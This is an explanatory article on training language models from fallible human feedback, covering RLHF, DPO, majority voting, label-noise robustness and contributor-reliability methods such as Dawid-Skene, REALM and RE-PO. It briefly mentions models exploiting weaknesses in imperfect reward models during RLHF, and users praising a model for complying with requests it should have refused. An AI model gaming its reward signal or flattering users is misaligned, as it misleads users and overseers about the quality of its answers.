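# Can AI systems learn from novices and students without absorbing their mistakes?

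## How models learn from people who can be wrong

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it a wide command of language, facts and computer code but does not teach it to answer questions reliably well, so developers train it further on feedback from people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to supply the feedback for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Some products instead collect feedback from ordinary users as they work, as Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods.

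All of these people can be wrong. Even the screened contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement is taste, but when two people give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Students will make more mistakes, and quite possibly the same ones as their classmates. A model trained on such feedback might repeat the mistakes, or it might end up better than the people who taught it.

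A contributor is anyone whose feedback goes into training. A learner is a contributor who is still learning the subject in question. The word never refers to the model.

Suppose beginners in a programming course use an AI tutor, and the college trains the tutor further on what the beginners do. One exercise has three lines of Python: `a = [1, 2, 3]`, then `b = a`, then `b.append(4)`. A beginner prints `a` and finds four numbers in it, because `b = a` gives the same list a second name instead of copying it. Most of the class thinks `b = a` makes a copy, so they look for the bug somewhere else.

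### What contributors hand over

The beginners can give the college five kinds of feedback. They can label an explanation of the bug as correct or incorrect, or write their own to serve as an example answer. They can pick the better of two explanations. They can rate a single explanation with a thumbs up or down or a number from 1 to 5. They can also keep talking to the tutor, and their next message is a reaction to its help.

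Comparisons became the standard form of feedback because choosing between answers is easier than writing one. A beginner who couldn't explain the list bug may still recognize a good explanation. But as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Developers more often keep ratings as background information than train on them directly, though they can make comparisons by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

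Reactions are the easiest feedback to collect and the hardest to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts them into praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and supplying the correction, and asking for clarification. In the 109 conversations annotated by hand for the paper, praise was rare and an unreliable sign of quality, since some users praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a separate small model that classifies each reaction as a yes, a no or unclear, and discards the unclear ones, such as silence, "hmm" or a user settling for the answer they got. Interpreting reactions better can only help so much because, as Kongsilp writes, "a reaction carries no information the user did not have." If a beginner thanks the tutor for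 a wrong explanation of the list bug, the college learns only that the beginner believes the explanation.

### From feedback to a trained model

The simplest way to use example answers is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each word that a contributor wrote, the training procedure applies a penalty of −log p, the cross-entropy loss, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Lowering the total penalty moves the model's probabilities toward the proportions in the data. If 60 percent of the class's explanations say that `b = a` makes a copy, a model that fits them perfectly will say so 60 percent of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case to show why imitation is not enough. A model should have knowledge of a misconception that half of people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers. Training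 on labels uses the same loss, with "correct" and "incorrect" in place of words.

Comparisons need an extra step, because "A is better than B" is not something to imitate. The usual approach gives every answer a hidden score, its reward r, and assumes the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the rule predicts that people will split 50–50. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73 percent will choose the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. Developers fit it so that the rule's probabilities match the choices people made. If 70 percent of the class prefers the explanation with the copying mistake, the best-fitting gap is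 ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in favor of the mistake. The fitting works the same way whether the 70 percent are right or wrong.

The number of comparisons can also make the data seem more informative than it is. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Those 36 come from one person looking at one question, so a single misunderstanding can affect them all.

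A reward model only scores. To change what the tutor writes, developers have the language model produce answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pushed too far it goes wrong, because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the model can drift a long way from where it started and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model. Training therefore maximizes

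expected reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF with the drift penalty.

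At that optimum, as Rafailov and colleagues set out, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β). Suppose the tutor can give only two explanations of the list bug, one right and one wrong, and starts out giving them equally often, while 70 percent of the class prefers the wrong one. With β at 1, the trained tutor gives the wrong explanation 70 percent of the time, matching the class. With β at 0.1, the value Kongsilp used for DPO, the odds that it gives the wrong explanation are about 4,800 to 1. If the 70 percent had preferred the right explanation, the same setting would have made the tutor give it almost every time, despite the other 30 percent's mistakes.

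The result also depends on the starting model. If the tutor begins by giving the right explanation 99 times in 100, then at β = 1 the class's preference changes little, and the tutor still gives the right explanation about 98 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 the preference outweighs the starting model, and the tutor is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, and a real reward model never fits people's choices exactly, so the figures show the direction of the effect more than they predict its size. But they do show that the same procedure can remove a mistake or reinforce it, depending on whether the majority is right, how sure the starting model was, and how strongly training favors the majority's preference.

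A system can learn from users' reactions in two ways. One is to imitate the attempts that users seemed to accept, as Kongsilp's system does each night, but if a user accepts a failed attempt out of politeness, the system learns to imitate the failure. The other is to use what the user said. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) run the model again on the original request, this time including the user's follow-up message, and compare the probability of each word of the original answer with and without that message. If the follow-up makes a word less likely, training lowers that word's probability. After training on 14,000 real conversations, one eight-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. The method doesn't check whether the follow-up is true. If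 a beginner objects that `b` is a copy, the update depends on how much that objection changes the model's probabilities.

### Four kinds of error

Feedback can be mistaken only if there is a right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that contributors can play: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, or having the authority to decide how a system should behave. Whether `b = a` copies a list is a matter of fact, and a beginner's answer is evidence about it, good or bad. But the class may have the authority to decide whether the tutor should sound brisk or chatty, in which case a vote for chatty isn't a mistake.

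When a question has a correct answer, the least troublesome mistake is a random slip, such as when a beginner understands a bug but clicks the wrong button. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes the standard model of such slips, in which every label has the same chance, below one half, of being flipped. Real mistakes usually cluster on harder questions. Almost every student spots a missing colon, but far fewer can follow what a program does to a list. Theorists model this by letting the chance of a flip vary by question, rising close to one half for the cases that are hardest to tell apart. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that comparison data typically follow this pattern, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous requests.

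Up to that point, the typical contributor is still more likely to be right than wrong on every question. That is no longer true when most contributors share a misconception. On the list bug, 70 percent of the class is wrong in the same way, so asking more classmates only makes the mistake look better established. Diochnos notes that crowdsourced and automatically produced labels may be systematically biased as well as noisy. Some models in the survey allow error rates above one half, but only for one of the two classes of answer.

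The remaining kind of error is judging the wrong thing, as when the college asks which explanation is better and the beginner reports which one was more pleasant to read. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested AI-rewritten Python error messages on programmers of varying skill. The programmers found these messages more readable and less demanding than the standard ones, but they did not fix significantly more bugs, or fix them faster or in fewer attempts. Lambert lists surface features that sway people's choices and can pass into models, including length, formatting and flattery.

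In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the question people are asked. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and people asked for an opinion they don't have will often make one up on the spot. Asking the same person twice can expose a made-up opinion, but not a consistent answer to a different question from the one the college meant. In practice the kinds of error overlap, because a beginner who can't follow either of two explanations can judge them by little except their style.

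### What counts as absorbing an error, and as doing better

A trained model absorbs an error when it reproduces a contributor's mistake on new cases and the same model trained on correct data would not. A tutor that repeats a wrong sentence about `a` and `b` may only have memorized it, but if it also tells someone that `settings = defaults` copies a dictionary, it has applied the misconception to new material. If a tutor trained on the lecturer's own explanations makes the same mistake, the beginners did not cause it.

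People who say that a model has done better than its teachers may be comparing it with the average teacher, the best teacher, or the same model trained on correct data. Suppose the average beginner in a class explains 60 percent of bugs correctly and the best explains 85 percent. An AI tutor trained on the whole class's feedback explains 80 percent correctly. It has done better than the average beginner but not the best one, and it is well short of the 97 percent it would have reached if trained on correct explanations.

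In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain how a model can outperform the best contributor to its training data, and they prove that plain imitation cannot achieve this. A model that fits the data perfectly gives each answer as often as contributors do on average, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest. The model needs an additional step, such as always giving its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote.

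Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure against correct data instead. They train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels, train the same strong model on correct labels to get a ceiling, and report how much of the distance from supervisor to ceiling the first version covers. With the average beginner as the supervisor, the tutor has covered 20 of 37 points, or 54 percent. In their experiments the supervisor is one small model standing in for a fallible human, so the average contributor and the best contributor are the same, and beating the supervisor says nothing about beating the best member of a crowd. (A footnote suggests trying labels from third graders.)

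These scores don't show whether a model has absorbed a particular mistake. A tutor could explain 90 percent of bugs correctly, more than any beginner in the class, and still get every copied-list bug wrong because the class got them wrong.

Researchers have taken four broad positions on learning from people who make mistakes. Some hold that the mistakes cancel out, because contributors err in different directions and a model fitted to all of them keeps what they have in common. Others propose estimating how often and in what way each contributor errs, then discounting the feedback to match. More optimistic researchers expect a capable model to surpass the people who train it, since pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge and the feedback need only show which task to do. More pessimistic researchers argue that training makes a model absorb mistakes and strengthens them, because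 it pushes the model toward whatever contributors reward, including what they reward by mistake.

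## The view that many people's mistakes cancel out

The argument that mistakes cancel out goes back at least to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under those assumptions, the group's chance of reaching the correct verdict rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

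### Counting votes

Suppose five students say whether a program has a bug, and each is right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four students are right. A vote among five is only a little better than asking one student. With 101 students, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, because the share of correct votes is usually close to 60 percent. If each student is right only 40 percent of the time, voting makes things worse. The majority is then right 32 percent of the time with five students and about 2 percent with 101.

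Mistakes cancel out more easily when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer doesn't need a majority and only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose 30 percent of students explain a bug correctly and the other 70 percent divide evenly among seven different mistakes, so that each mistake gets 10 percent. In groups of 100 such students, the correct explanation will be the most common more than 99 percent of the time. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended Condorcet's theorem to votes of this kind.

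A "correct" or "incorrect" label and a choice between two explanations each allow only two answers, so the typical contributor has to be right more than half the time for mistakes to cancel out. Explanations that students write themselves can go wrong in many ways, so their mistakes can scatter more widely.

### How imitation can become a vote

A college that trains an AI tutor trains one model on everything the students wrote, rather than holding a vote on every question. Zhang and colleagues proved that plain copying can't beat the best of those students. How the model picks its answers after training can change the result.

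A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation and then draws one at random. Developers adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of τ usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so values below 1 make the likeliest answers likelier still. If the trained tutor gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and a single wrong one 40 percent, it answers correctly 60 percent of the time at τ = 1, 69 percent at τ = 0.5 and 98 percent at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the tutor always gives the answer that was most common among its contributors, as if they had voted. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature lets the model beat its best contributor exactly when the winner of that vote would.

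They also worked out two cases in which it does. The first involves only one contributor, who knows the right answers but sometimes replaces one with a random choice. A model that learns from this person and always gives its most probable answer avoids these mistakes. In the second case, contributors know different things. Suppose each of ten students understands a different one of ten topics and guesses among four answers on the rest. Each student scores 32.5 percent on average. But on any question, one student knows the answer and the other nine guess, so the right answer gets an average of 32.5 percent of the class's responses and each wrong answer gets 22.5 percent. With enough data, a model that always gives the most common answer gets everything right.

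A trained model also has an advantage over a real ballot, because it can pool what students wrote about similar programs even if no two students looked at the same one. But the proofs don't cover this case, since they assume that every contributor answers every question.

### The chess experiment

Chess was a convenient test because players have ratings and almost every position is new. Zhang and colleagues trained several small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, where the average player is rated about 1500. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or anyone's rating. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program,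 and counted a game as lost if the model couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. They beat their caps only at low temperatures. In 100 games by the model with the lowest cap, its move matched Stockfish's first choice 22.6 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 25.1 percent at 0.75 and 29.6 percent at 0.001. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature added only about two percentage points to the chance of winning on an average move, but the gain was much larger in a few positions. The theory would predict this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, and different players blunder in different positions.

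The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player isn't a 2000 player with random mistakes. To support this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found the most variety among players rated up to 1000 and the least among players rated up to 1500.

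Three models are too few to establish that explanation, and moves can vary without the mistakes being independent. An older program provides some support for it, however. Zhang and colleagues mention that Maia 1, a model that learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200, also plays at about 1500. Three groups of players of different strength therefore produced models of roughly equal strength. One possible reason is that voting removes slips but leaves misunderstandings, which weaker and stronger amateurs may share. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

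### Other ways to beat the contributors

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers voting as only one of its mechanisms and calls it denoising. The researchers invented a web of facts about fictional people and places, so that a model couldn't know any answers from pretraining, and simulated contributors with different beliefs about them. In the denoising experiment, each of 100 contributors knew a random 20 percent of the facts and had a separately drawn false belief about each of the rest. On a typical fact, about 20 contributors agreed on the truth and the other 80 gave scattered wrong answers. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on what the contributors wrote and then answered over 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, where it sampled answers according to their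 probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the contributors' own 20 percent.

The mechanism called selection works when people write more about what they know. The proof that copying can't beat the best contributor assumes that everyone answers the same mix of questions. Suppose one student is always right about lists and right half the time about loops, while another is the reverse. Each scores 75 percent on an even mix of the two topics. If each devotes nine-tenths of their writing to their strong topic, then 95 percent of what the tutor reads on either topic is correct, and even a tutor that only copies what it reads scores 95 percent. In the simulations, contributors who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their specialties.

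Abreu and colleagues propose selection as the solution to shared misconceptions, which they say are common among people who don't know a subject. Their simulation is a weaker test of this than it seems, because by their description it still draws each contributor's false beliefs at random. Selection may also be hard to achieve in a classroom. When everyone has to do the same exercises, students who misunderstand lists write as much about lists as students who understand them. A forum where students choose which questions to answer might come closer to the selection they describe.

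The remaining mechanism, generalization, applies to questions that no single contributor can answer. If one contributor knows which city a person was born in and another knows which country the city is in, a model might put the two facts together. This worked much less well. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 80,000 examples of such combinations, answered 34 percent of new ones correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. Its accuracy passed 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. The contributors in this experiment made no mistakes, so it shows how a model can combine partial knowledge, but not whether it can do so when some of the facts are wrong.

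### Random labels and systematic ones

Researchers had found a similar tolerance for mistakes in image recognition years earlier. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10 by pure chance, yet the best network still identified 91 percent of new digits correctly. Each training example shifts the network's settings. The random labels shift them in so many directions that their effects roughly cancel, while the correct labels keep shifting them the same way. The network still needs enough correct labels, and that number rises with the share of random ones. With ten random labels for each correct one, about 2,000 correct labels were enough for 90 percent accuracy,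 but with fifty it took about 10,000.

As in a vote with many answers, the limit is the error rate at which the right label is no more common than each wrong one. With K possible labels and an error rate of ε spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right label appears with probability 1 − ε and each wrong label with probability ε/(K − 1). These are equal when ε = (K − 1)/K, which is 90 percent for ten labels and 50 percent for two. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, certain networks lose no accuracy until the error rate reaches that point.

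The limit drops to 50 percent when the errors all go the same way, however many labels there are. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared the two kinds of error on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With a third of the labels wrong, a network scored 89 percent if the errors were random and 88 percent if every error in a category pointed to the same wrong category. With half the labels wrong, it scored 85 percent with random errors but 41 percent with errors that all pointed the same way. In that last case, the photographs in each category had the right label and a single wrong label equally often, so the labels gave the network no basis for choosing between them.

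Peng and Jin also trained GPT-2 on text in which they had replaced half of the words to be predicted with random ones. Its average loss on clean text, the −log p penalty, rose from 2.87 to 3.59. The increase of 0.72 is close to ln 2, or 0.69, the increase expected if the model learned the language about as well as before and also learned that half of all words are random. The model copied the noise, but because the noise was spread over about 50,000 tokens, it would rarely have changed the model's most probable next word.

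Such results can make feedback look safer than it is, because a model that learns from limited data loses accuracy well before the limit. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to sort messages, using about 2,800 examples. Making 20 percent of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. When the same number of wrong labels all named the most easily confused option, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a language model wrote the original labels, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to labels from people.

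An overall error rate also doesn't show where the errors are concentrated. If a class mislabels 10 percent of all programs, the mislabeled ones may include nearly every program that copies a list, and the wrong label will easily win the vote on those programs. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) concentrated errors where they would do the most damage, and accuracy fell significantly at error rates of only 10 and 20 percent.

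### What happens when mistakes aren't independent

Students can make the same mistake without copying from one another, because they have the same lecturer, the same textbook and often the same everyday sense of what an equals sign means. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these common causes, and they undermine Condorcet's independence assumption even in a secret ballot.

Suppose students are still right 60 percent of the time on average, but they are right 70 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and only 20 percent of the time on the rest, where the textbook is misleading. A vote among five students is right 68 percent of the time, just as before, so shared errors can be almost undetectable in small groups. A vote among 101 students is right about 80 percent of the time instead of 98, and adding more students doesn't help, because a large class gets nearly every ordinary question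 right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

Real contributors fall somewhere in between. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to sort the same kind of small photographs into ten categories, with three workers to each photograph. Individual labels were wrong about 18 percent of the time, and a majority vote cut that to 9 percent. If the workers' errors had been independent and evenly spread, the vote would have cut it to about 6 percent. When workers had 100 categories to choose from, the most common label for some categories, such as streetcars and pine trees, was wrong, and adding more workers with the same habits would not fix that.

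A low temperature does harm in cases like these because it makes a popular mistake almost certain, even though it removes scattered ones. On the list bug, lowering the temperature has the same effect as lowering β in RLHF. A tutor that imitates the class gives the wrong explanation 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 84 percent at 0.5 and nearly always at 0.1. Lowering the temperature also hides the disagreement within the class. At a temperature of 1, a student who asks the tutor the same question twice has a 42 percent chance of getting two conflicting explanations, and so a reason to doubt one of them. At 0.1, the student will almost always get the same wrong explanation both times.

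## The view that mistakes can be measured and discounted

A majority vote counts every student equally, even when one is right far more often than the rest. A college that records who gave each label can estimate how often each student is wrong and weight their labels accordingly. If it knows only the class's overall error rate, it can still adjust training to account for that. Both methods need error rates, which the college usually has to estimate without an answer key.

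### Estimating who is reliable

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in their 1979 paper *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had in mind medical records, where different doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Their method treats the true answer to each question as unknown and estimates a table of error rates for each contributor, with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the contributor might give.

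The table matters because people often make one kind of mistake much more than another. Suppose a beginner says "no bug" about 95 percent of programs that have no bug, but catches the bug in only 30 percent of programs that have one. The beginner's report of a bug is strong evidence, because it is six times as likely when there is a bug as when there isn't (0.30/0.05). A "no bug" is weak evidence, because it is only 1.4 times as likely when the program is fine as when it has a bug (0.95/0.70).

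The method alternates between two steps, usually starting from a majority vote:

1. Using the current tables, calculate how probable each answer is for each question. For a given answer, this means multiplying how common that answer is overall by the chance that each contributor would have given the label they did. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate the tables. A student's rate of missing bugs becomes the share of "no bug" among their labels, with each program counted in proportion to the probability that it has a bug.

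The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. No round makes the observed labels less probable, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

Suppose Ana is right 90 percent of the time, and Ben and Chloe are each right 60 percent of the time. Ana says a program has a bug, while Ben and Chloe say it doesn't. If half of all programs have bugs, the odds that Ana is right are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

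A majority vote would have gone the other way. It would take six students like Ben to outvote Ana.

The college can estimate these rates from the labels alone, because more reliable students agree with the others more often. If the three make mistakes independently, Ana agrees with Ben on 58 percent of programs and with Chloe on 58 percent, while Ben and Chloe agree on only 52 percent. With enough programs, the first round gives estimates of 82 percent for Ana and 76 percent for each of the other two. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 90 percent for Ana and 60 percent for Ben and Chloe.

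But the three would agree exactly as often if Ana were right 10 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. Unlabeled data may not be enough to show whom to trust, so the method must rely on the assumption that contributors are mostly right.

### Hard questions and generous graders

Dawid and Skene's tables make no distinction between a missing colon and a copied list. Whitehill and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each question. In their model, the chance that a contributor labels a question correctly is

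sigmoid(ability × ease)

where ease is always positive. A student with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance on a question with an ease of 1, but only 55 percent if the ease is 0.1. The method estimates ability, ease and the true answers together, and it labeled images more accurately than a majority vote.

In this model, difficulty can lower a capable student's accuracy to chance but not below it, so difficulty can't explain why most of the class gets the list bug wrong. The misconception is therefore the answer that fits the model best, unless the students who disagree with it have much higher estimated ability.

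Grades need a different model because they are numbers. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Huang and colleagues, 2013) examines online courses in which students grade one another's work. It treats each grade as the sum of the work's true score, the grader's usual bias and random scatter. Suppose an assignment gets 90 from a student who typically grades 10 points too high, with a scatter of 10 points, and 60 from an unbiased student with a scatter of 5. Removing the bias turns the 90 into 80. The second student's grade then counts four times as much as the first's, because weights are inversely proportional to the square of the scatter. The estimate is (80 + 4 × 60)/5 = 64, compared with a plain average of 75.

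In one version of the model, a grader's reliability also depends on the grader's own score, since students who did an assignment badly may be poor judges of it. In tests on about 63,000 peer grades from a Coursera course, corrections of this kind made the grades significantly more accurate. But they only remove differences between graders, so if the whole class overrates long answers, the estimated "true" scores for those answers will also be too high.

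### Using the model to judge its contributors

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to label the same question, because it compares them with one another. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, compare contributors with the language model they are training, so one label per question is enough. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

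P(label) = β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible answers, and β is the contributor's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the usual −log penalty on this probability, adjusting the model and every β together. Contributors whose labels fit the model's predictions get a high β, and the model's predictions come to depend mostly on those contributors.

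Suppose a student picks one of four answers, and the model gives that answer a probability of 5 percent. The label changes the model 64 percent as much as it would in ordinary fine-tuning if the student's β is 0.9, and 2 percent as much if β is 0.1.

The researchers tested REALM on four collections of labels from people. Crowd workers labeled three of them, which cover personal attacks on Wikipedia, toxic comments on Wikipedia, and positive and negative movie reviews. Trained raters labeled the fourth, GoEmotions, which covers emotions in Reddit comments. The table gives the percentage of new items that a 250-million-parameter model classified correctly after training on all the labels in the pool.

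| Labels | Ignoring who gave them | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| WikiToxicity | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| SentPolarity | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

Correct labels would have produced a score of 96.3 percent on WikiAttack. REALM also worked there with a single label per comment, scoring 92.4 percent compared with 84.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Across the three crowd-worker collections, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points.

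These pools had an unusually wide range of ability, because the researchers kept only the best and worst workers, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 on WikiAttack. REALM made no real difference on GoEmotions, where the raters were all about equally good. A class that has just started learning about lists might be more like the GoEmotions raters, except that everyone would be about equally bad.

### One good contributor against two bad ones

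For a more controlled test, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three contributors answering multiple-choice questions. In the hardest pool, one contributor was right 90 percent of the time and the other two only 10 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options. Overall, 37 percent of the labels were correct. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, ordinary fine-tuning on these labels gave 49.1 percent accuracy and REALM gave 57.9 percent. Correct labels would have given 59.6 percent. REALM's estimates of β were 0.84 for the good contributor and 0.02 for each of the others.

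The older methods did badly when all three contributors answered every question. On OpenBookQA, majority vote led to 43.0 percent accuracy and REALM to 56.6. Dawid-Skene led to 19.4 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Two bad contributors can bias Dawid-Skene's estimates toward a false consensus, because the method uses only the labels. REALM starts with a pretrained model that can already answer some of the questions correctly.

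That knowledge probably explains REALM's most surprising result, which came from a pool of one good contributor and nine bad ones. The right answer made up only 18 percent of the labels, and each wrong answer about 27 percent. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell to 20.9 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, but REALM still reached 53.2 percent.

REALM's formula assumes that mistakes are random guesses, so the researchers also tried mistakes that follow a pattern. In one test, more than half of every contributor's mistakes fell on the same wrong option. In another, which they call systematic noise, each contributor always made the same kind of mistake, but the kind differed between contributors. REALM's average advantage for the 250-million-parameter model fell from 10.5 points with random mistakes to 5.1 with systematic ones.

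Much of that fall seems to come from how the simulation worked. Its formula shifted each wrong label a fixed number of places from the right answer. With only two or three options, one contributor's shift landed back on the right answer. On the three tests with four or five options, the average advantage hardly changed. It was 7.3 points with random mistakes, 7.1 with systematic ones and 6.1 when contributors favored the same wrong option.

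So REALM can handle some shared errors. But the good contributor in these tests was equally good on every question, and no question misled every contributor.

REALM is weaker when there are only two options, because a random guess is right half the time and is harder to tell from knowledge. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, the contributor who was right 90 percent of the time got a β of only 0.28. The method still reached 65 percent accuracy with one good contributor and two bad ones, but only 44 percent with one good and nine bad. A contributor who is wrong 90 percent of the time on such questions is very informative, since the college could reverse every label. Dawid and Skene's tables allow for that, but REALM can only ignore such a person because β can't go below zero.

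This is a serious limitation for the college because its labels have only two options, "correct" and "incorrect." REALM also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't learn from explanations that students write themselves.

### Reliability in comparisons

Comparisons have two options as well, but researchers have adapted reliability estimates to them. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate the probability w that a contributor chose the better answer:

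w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to the contributor's choice, and η is the contributor's reliability. Ordinary training pushes p toward 100 percent, while RE-PO pushes it toward w. If p is 20 percent, w is 69 percent for a contributor who is right 90 percent of the time and 37 percent for one who is right 70 percent of the time. After each batch, η moves toward the average w of the contributor's recent choices.

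The main test with real contributors used MultiPref, a collection of comparisons from 227 people. On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised a Llama 3 model's win rate, corrected for answer length, from 36.7 percent with ordinary DPO to 41.1 percent. A Mistral model's win rate rose from 28.8 to 31.8 percent.

RE-PO's largest gain, 7 points, came from a different dataset that didn't record who made each choice, so Cao and colleagues treated all of its labels as the work of one person. The method could therefore discount individual choices that the model gave a low probability, but not unreliable people.

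RE-PO therefore depends heavily on the model's own judgment. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers each contributor's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already accurate, but they warn that it may assign high confidence to wrong labels if the model starts out badly wrong. For example, a tutor that began with the copying misconception would give its lowest reliability scores to the students who understood lists.

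Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, stay closer to Dawid and Skene. For each contributor, they estimate an error table covering three answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. They drop comparisons that come out as ties and give the rest more weight in training if reliable contributors agree about them, though even an evenly split comparison keeps half the full weight.

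On MultiPref, this raised a Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. The win rate was 35.8 percent without them and 37.5 percent without the extra weighting. But the estimates also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties from 12 to 29 percent, which changed the comparisons used for training. Some of the improvement may come simply from dropping contested comparisons.

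A second dataset had no contributor names, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The win rate still rose by 3 points, slightly more than with real identities, which is another reason to doubt that knowing the contributors was essential.

Both methods assume that every comparison has a right answer, at least in a statistical sense. If most of the class likes chatty explanations and one student prefers brisk ones, that student will get a low reliability score for having different tastes.

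### Correcting for a known error rate

A college may know roughly how often labels are wrong, even if it doesn't know who gave each one. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to use that rate to change the training penalty so that the mistakes average out.

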